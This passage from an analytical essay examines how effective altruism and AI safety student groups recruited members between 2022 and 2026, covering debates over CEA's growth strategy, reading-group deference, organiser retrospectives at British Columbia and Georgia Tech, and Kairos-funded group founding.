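She defended retreats while accepting that they could go well or badly, and apologised to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's own events. She argued that students rarely have time in ordinary life to think about large questions, and that a retreat lets them meet people who have acted on the answers. Her own first few retreats had been intense and she had often felt she did not belong, but she still thought they had been hugely valuable. It had helped to have another community to return to, where people could challenge what she had heard.

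McCurdy said that most of organisers' pay came from an Open Philanthropy programme that CEA did not run. CEA had made its own smaller stipends opt-in and was considering ending them. As a student, she had worked several part-time jobs, and being paid to organise had let her spend that time on her group instead. So pay can buy time for an organiser who would otherwise need another job, even if it bought little of Banerjee's time.

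McCurdy had been thinking about these problems before his post. In a conference talk in early 2023, she described "Skeptical Serena", who asks whether anyone can predict the long-term effects of an action. "Zealous Zack" gives her a confident answer that misses the point, then moves on to someone else. Serena leaves, and the group fills up with people like "Easily Persuadable Ellie". The resemblance to Alice and Bob is strong, but the written version of the talk does not mention Hawking, and the Forum does not list it among the posts that link to the essay. McCurdy had worked with student groups for years and could have reached the same idea from experience.

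McCurdy's talk also warned of mistakes in the other direction. One imaginary organiser lets the group spend its time on any cause a member cares about, and another dismisses a student interested in conflict between great powers. In the written version, published a year or more later, she said she had probably become too worried about the risks of community building and had been less openly enthusiastic about it as a result. She now considered that a mistake. Like Hawking, she relied mostly on anecdotes, which she acknowledged.

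### The dispute over growth

Harri Besceli, who had worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021, renewed the argument on 28 May 2026 with *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, which criticised the strategy CEA had published in 2025. The strategy centred on growth, which CEA called "Community Building 101". CEA expected growth to help because new people would act on the movement's principles in their careers and donations. It also wanted to show that the movement was recovering from the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's most prominent supporters. CEA's 2026 progress report gave growth figures for the different stages of its recruiting funnel.

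Besceli thought a funnel was a poor way to help people explore "How can I do the most good?", because the question isn't open if community builders have already decided which careers people should end up in. For example, when he ran CEA's community-building grants from 2018 to 2021, he judged them mainly by cases in which a group member had gone on to a potentially high-impact job. He now regards this as a mistake, because it gave organisers who offered career advice a financial reason to steer people towards jobs that CEA would recognise.

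This is the kind of example Aung asked for in 2022, although it concerns jobs rather than the number of HEAs. Besceli found it difficult to say what effect the incentive had. His broader claim, that the movement is becoming more ideological, rests largely on impressions and a Twitter poll.

McCurdy, by then in charge of growth at CEA, replied that an open question helps nobody if people never act on the answer. She wrote that CEA needed measures to tell whether people were acting, though every measure had drawbacks and could be gamed. She asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community. The request is reasonable, but people who have been put off are among the least likely to read it.

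Others who replied to *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* defended persuasion more directly. Félix Dorn, who works in communications, saw no point in giving newcomers a full account of the movement's faults, because at that stage they only want to know whether it can help them have an impact. A group has to simplify to be heard. That seems true of a poster or a website, but much less so of an eight-week fellowship.

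Tristan Katz compared community builders to science teachers, who explain what is known while encouraging students to question it. When asked whether the movement's conclusions were as secure as cell biology, Katz said they were closer to economics or conservation biology. The comparison works only if teachers can produce the evidence when students ask, and Hawking's second friend had met facilitators who could not.

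James Herbert pointed to the movement's own survey, in which overall satisfaction had held steady up to 2024, although people who had joined earlier were less satisfied. Someone else noted that CEA had adopted its growth strategy too recently for those figures to reflect it. Gemma, a board member of EA UK, suggested instead measuring how confident members felt explaining their reasoning to friends and family outside the movement. A Quaker commenter suggested that groups pay administrators but keep volunteers as leaders, as Quakers do. That would reduce the financial pressure Besceli described, but not the shortage of time that Aung had found among volunteers.

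Someone from the group in Lund, Sweden, said that it had a range of goals for its members and had not focused on career changes to please CEA. They added that the Groups Resource Center, CEA's collection of guidance for people starting and running groups, recommends "posts like this one" to new community builders. The Forum's record of links shows that the comment linked to Hawking's essay. McCurdy helped put the Resource Center together, according to *Launching the EA Groups Resource Centre*. Earlier, in 2022, one commenter had asked for something like the essay to be added to the handbook for student groups, and another knew of a recruiting effort that had cited it internally as a description of what to avoid. Neither the second 2022 commenter nor the one from Lund could say whether anyone had recruited differently because of the essay.

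## How did AI safety groups and fellowships recruit afterwards?

### Traces of the essay

The most direct evidence that Hawking's essay affected recruiting is a second-hand account in a comment under *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*. The commenter, Elizabeth, described a recruiting effort that had cited the essay internally as something to avoid, but didn't name the effort or say whether it was related to AI safety.

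Another reader said the essay would change their attitude to community building, because they had not realized how important it was to answer critics to the critics' satisfaction. A second, who had led fellowships, worried that they had been the kind of facilitator who never returned to a disputed assumption. It is unclear whether either of them later behaved differently.

The Forum's record of links to the essay shows no sign that AI safety organisers used it. About four in five of the links date from 2022, and none of the linking posts has a title about running an AI safety group. The essay may still have influenced organisers, since the record would not include private handbooks or people who read the essay without citing it.

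Banerjee named Hawking's essay in *University EA groups need fixing*, and an essay on AI safety outreach, published later in August 2023, links to Banerjee's account, so it also connects indirectly to Hawking's. But its writer first drafted it in December 2022, months before Banerjee's account appeared. The writer may have read Hawking's essay or may simply have attended similar reading groups.

### Why AI safety groups separated

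According to a guide for organisers, there were more than 80 effective altruism groups at universities in 2022, but only 16 known groups ran significant AI safety activities. By that November the number had risen to about 30, and by 2024 organisers estimated there were around 70 AI safety groups.

The guide's main argument for such groups was that they reached different people. An average computer science student would not connect "effective altruism" with computers, but a reading group on AI could attract dozens of applicants, many of whom just wanted to learn about deep learning. Nine universities had just run AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course in which four to six students met weekly with a facilitator. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.) The guide compared this course to the introductory fellowship, so the new groups adopted the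 format that had disappointed Hawking's second friend.

The guide also suggested leaving the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity to appear more mainstream. This may well have brought in more applicants, but a student who signs up to learn about machine learning and then finds that much of the course is about human extinction has some reason to feel steered.

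Jamie B (Jamie Bernardi), the Cambridge organiser who had overheard students calling the movement a cult, also preferred groups built around one problem, but for a different reason: they required a more manageable commitment and did not have to become part of anyone's identity. Bernardi co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses in AI safety and began as Cambridge reading groups in 2021. The move towards single-subject teaching had therefore started before Hawking wrote. Bernardi had taken four years to reach the forefront of the field and wanted newcomers to have a faster way in.

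Students had been building separate AI safety groups for more than a year when William MacAskill proposed, in August 2023, that AI safety have its own movement. He mostly wanted to protect effective altruism. Global health and animal welfare had movements of their own before effective altruists took them up, but AI safety had largely developed within effective altruism, and MacAskill feared it would end up "eating" effective altruism. If AI safety had a separate movement, effective altruism could go back to asking how to do the most good without AI safety increasingly being the answer. Someone who had come to AI safety through effective altruism's principles objected that pushing such people out would go against what the movement stood for.

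A group that covers only AI safety avoids one of the complaints in Hawking's essay. The first friend felt she could not be partly involved, but a student can attend an AI safety reading group without donating income or forming a view on farm animals. These groups may still pressure students to commit their whole careers, and they have more reason than most to want this, since even Hawking accepted that AI safety needs people who commit fully.

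The complaint about a conclusion fixed in advance is harder to assess. The second friend had objected to a choice that only looked free, and an AI safety group's name at least makes its conclusion clear. But the group also leaves less room for Alice, who may want to know whether the subject deserves so much attention. As MacAskill himself described the difficulty, someone who expects the world to end soon sees a person who disagrees as useless at best and possibly harmful. A movement devoted to AI risk would probably contain a higher proportion of people who feel that way.

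The separation was also incomplete. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023), a plan for helping AI safety groups, began as a CEA project. The next year, organisers at a workshop voted 9 to 3.5 (some votes counted as halves) against the claim that it was fine to hold joint socials with a campus effective altruism group. They were less sure about actively distancing themselves from such groups. Some worried that each group's reputation would put off students who liked the other, while others valued the motivation and shared organisers that came with the connection.

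### Deference in reading groups

The August 2023 outreach essay describes how a reading group can produce people who believe that AI is dangerous without knowing why. Many organisers aren't experts in machine learning, and because they want members to start contributing, they have little incentive to check whether an argument is sound. They may quote the share of surveyed researchers who gave a certain chance of catastrophe without adding that experts disagree widely. Or they may present it as inevitable that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like power and resources, an idea called instrumental convergence.

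Members may skim the readings and go along with the facilitator. Some notice that they are confused but leave believing the conclusion anyway. This is close to what happens to Bob. The essay adds that people who misunderstand the problem are likely to do useless research on it, a harm Hawking had not made explicit. Bad arguments also put off machine learning researchers, who can see the flaws.

The writer suggested several remedies:

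- Members should do the reading during the meeting, so that everyone has actually done it.
- Facilitators should open by asking someone to summarise the argument, and check whether members can make a strong case for or against it.
- Organisers should invite disagreement but also push back on it, since agreeing politely with every objection teaches nobody anything.
- Nobody should go into a conversation aiming to persuade. Organisers could spend that effort helping motivated people apply for opportunities.

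The last suggestion may help less than it seems to, because an organiser who stops trying to persuade people can still, like Banerjee, give nearly all their attention to those who already agree.

The writer also gave reasons why this might be overrated. People may do useful work without their own view of why AI safety matters, and those who try to form one may end up confused and do nothing. Other activities could be a better use of time, or the standard of reasoning could already be good enough. And since alignment researchers disagree about a lot, what looks like bad reasoning may only be a different starting point. The first reason seems right for an engineer working under someone else's direction, but much less convincing for a student who will lead next year's reading group.

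### What organisers learned by 2024

In 2024, organisers from 13 AI safety groups pooled their experience. Seven universities contributed written retrospectives, and about 15 organisers voted on a list of claims at a workshop. They voted 9 to 2 in favour of doing the readings during sessions. Their reasons were mostly practical, since many participants did not read thoroughly at home and remembered more when they had just finished reading. In-session reading was also one of the outreach essay's remedies for deference, but a group could adopt it without sharing that concern.

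They also reversed the earlier advice on publicity. They agreed by 9 to 0.5 that advertising should mention catastrophic risks explicitly, but voted 8 to 3.5 against being as truthful as possible in outreach, "including being ~doomy". That wording combines truthfulness with gloom, so some of them may have been rejecting only the gloom. Still, an organiser who privately expects disaster and presents a milder view is open to the second friend's complaint.

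Most of them wanted to be selective. They voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory fellowships, and they liked applications that took at least 15 minutes because these screened out people likely to drop out. A form that long probably also screens out some curious doubters who don't yet see why they should spend 15 minutes on it.

The organisers saw sending students into high-impact jobs as a central part of a group's purpose. When they discussed people who left, they focused mainly on retention. They recommended good food, printed readings and, less confidently, shorter courses that would waste less effort on people who weren't going to continue. None of their 27 takeaways was to ask people why they left, although this had been among Hawking's easiest suggestions to carry out.

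### British Columbia: plenty of interest, few career changes

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a group that Lucy and Josh founded at the University of British Columbia in 2024, after getting the idea at a Global Challenges Project workshop. They hoped to get one to three students really excited in the first year, and to have at least four people working on AI safety within two years because of the group. More than 50 people joined their programmes in the first year, and their events averaged over 30 attendees.

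The introductory course followed the newer format of about an hour of silent reading, an hour of discussion, and dinner, with no homework. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rating rose from 3.41 in the first session to 3.69 in the seventh, while the median stayed at 3.5.

Even that small rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Twenty-two people answered the first time and 16 the second. The average could have risen to 3.69 without any change in views if those 16 were all among the original 22 and the other six had initially averaged about 2.7. Hawking worried about this kind of selection effect, and a survey of only those still attending can't separate it from persuasion.

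Lucy and Josh knew of about seven former participants who were now working in AI safety, and guessed that the group had influenced at least some of them. That is more than their original target, if the group was the cause. Josh had still expected more. He had arrived believing that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of causing human extinction within a decade, and was confused that participants did not seem to agree. He offered several explanations, including scarce jobs, money, family expectations and the months or years it can take to absorb the arguments. He did not mention that some participants might have understood the arguments and found them weak.

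Lucy and Josh's advice on how to define AI safety raises a similar problem. The group began with a broad definition that included bias, misinformation and deepfakes, and found that most members cared mainly about these present-day harms. The people worried about extinction were consistently outnumbered, and the two sides struggled over the group's direction. Lucy and Josh recommend that groups focused on catastrophic risks start small and establish that focus in their culture before expanding.

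This would have spared everyone some frustration, and it is fairer to a student who would rather work on deepfakes. But the broad group had members who disagreed with the organisers and kept coming, as Hawking wanted. A founder who sets the group's culture before most people arrive will have fewer such members.

### Georgia Tech: counting engaged members

*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, reviews 2024–25 at Georgia Tech, where the AI safety group received more than 160 applications for its introductory fellowship and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. More than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had done the fellowship, but fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members, or at most about 25 of roughly 100 to 130 people. The review doesn't report what the rest thought. They were not necessarily put off, and many may have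 got what they came for.

The group chose facilitators for their knowledge of AI safety and for being good with people, the traits fellows said were most useful, and thought it worth paying them. This suggests that the group took one of Hawking's concerns seriously, whether or not its organisers had heard of him, since a facilitator who knows the subject has a better chance of answering Alice's questions.

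The group also tried activities where students made something. About half of those who submitted work to its track at a campus hackathon went on to the fellowship or became engaged members. They had already shown more initiative than most applicants, so the comparison with the fellowship isn't fair. At the University of British Columbia, only two people came to a similar project day, which was held the week before finals and had no mentors.

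Yixiong and Parv measured progress by applicants, active members, resources and, eventually, people working in AI safety. In the comments, someone from the group suggested helping students publish their first work. A publication is harder to fake than enthusiasm, but Goodhart's law still applies. In a comment on Hawking's essay, Joe Collman had pointed out that AI safety researchers get little feedback on the most important questions, so rewarding visibly impressive results could draw them away from useful ones.

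### Recruiting against a deadline

Early in 2025, after a workshop for organisers in Berkeley, one participant wrote a strategy for groups that expected powerful AI soon. It relied partly on a forecaster's estimate of a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2027. The writer reasoned that AI would by then be doing the safety research, so recruits had to become useful within two or three years. The strategy advised groups to focus on graduate students, professors and skilled researchers, to run selective training, and to prefer small gatherings of well-informed people to large events.

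Georgia Tech's group drew similar conclusions. It planned to market less to undergraduates, because a good first-year would need at least two years to gain enough skill for a job in industry, while most graduate students only needed to redirect their research.

Groups that expect advanced AI soon have less reason to spend years persuading sceptics. A sceptic who takes three years to come round is a good recruit if advanced AI is twenty years away, but almost no use to this plan if it is three years away. Graduate students and professors are harder to impress with weak arguments than first-years are, though, so groups that try to recruit them may have to reason better. The organisers who met in 2024 had found graduate students difficult to engage, and suggested offering them leadership or mentoring roles.

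In the case for small gatherings, the strategy's writer expected new members to be about as capable as existing ones, because capable people attract others like them. If that is true of ability, it may be true of outlook too, which would give a reason, missing from Hawking's argument, to expect newcomers to resemble members. Hawking's fear that selection would compound over the years depended on that resemblance. It seems doubtful when a group recruits at a freshers' fair but quite likely when it recruits through friends and colleagues.

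Some people disagreed with the shift. A commenter on the strategy said that people with little experience had often done some of the best work in AI safety, and that undergraduates might be the better choice even over two years. An organiser at the University of Chicago argued that student groups have the most influence if there are five or more years left, so they should plan for that case even if they think it less likely.

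### Founding more groups

Since July 2025, Kairos, a non-profit that supports AI safety groups, has been responsible for much of the funding that Open Philanthropy used to give the groups' organisers. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* announced the change. The fellowship offers money for group expenses and an experienced organiser as a mentor. *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* says that graduate students can also apply for a stipend for their time, but mentions none for undergraduates. If undergraduates get none, that would partly answer Banerjee's objection to paying students to run clubs.

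AI safety organizations still use a recruiting funnel. Kairos' *AI Safety Groups Resource Center* arranges opportunities in a rough funnel, from first reading about AI safety to taking a course, doing an internship and getting a full-time job. BlueDot Impact similarly describes its work as finding people who could help and supporting them to work full-time on the most important problems. More than 10,000 people have taken its courses.

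In July 2026, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project funded by Kairos, began looking for students to found AI safety groups at universities. The initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* reports that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had one. The team searches social media and online communities for promising students, tries to convince them to start a group, and helps them with co-founders, a website and a first plan. The team says strong recruits often go from vague interest to a full-time job within 6 to 12 months.

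These founders should get more help than the inexperienced organisers who worried Hawking, but some will never have thought of running a group until someone talked them into it. In a 20-minute first call, the team screens candidates for "mission alignment", knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time.

People who go on to Pathfinder must know enough to explain the main concerns about AI to a beginner. Pathfinder's published criteria don't mention testing applicants on counterarguments, which CEA did, although a beginner like Alice would probably raise one in the first session.
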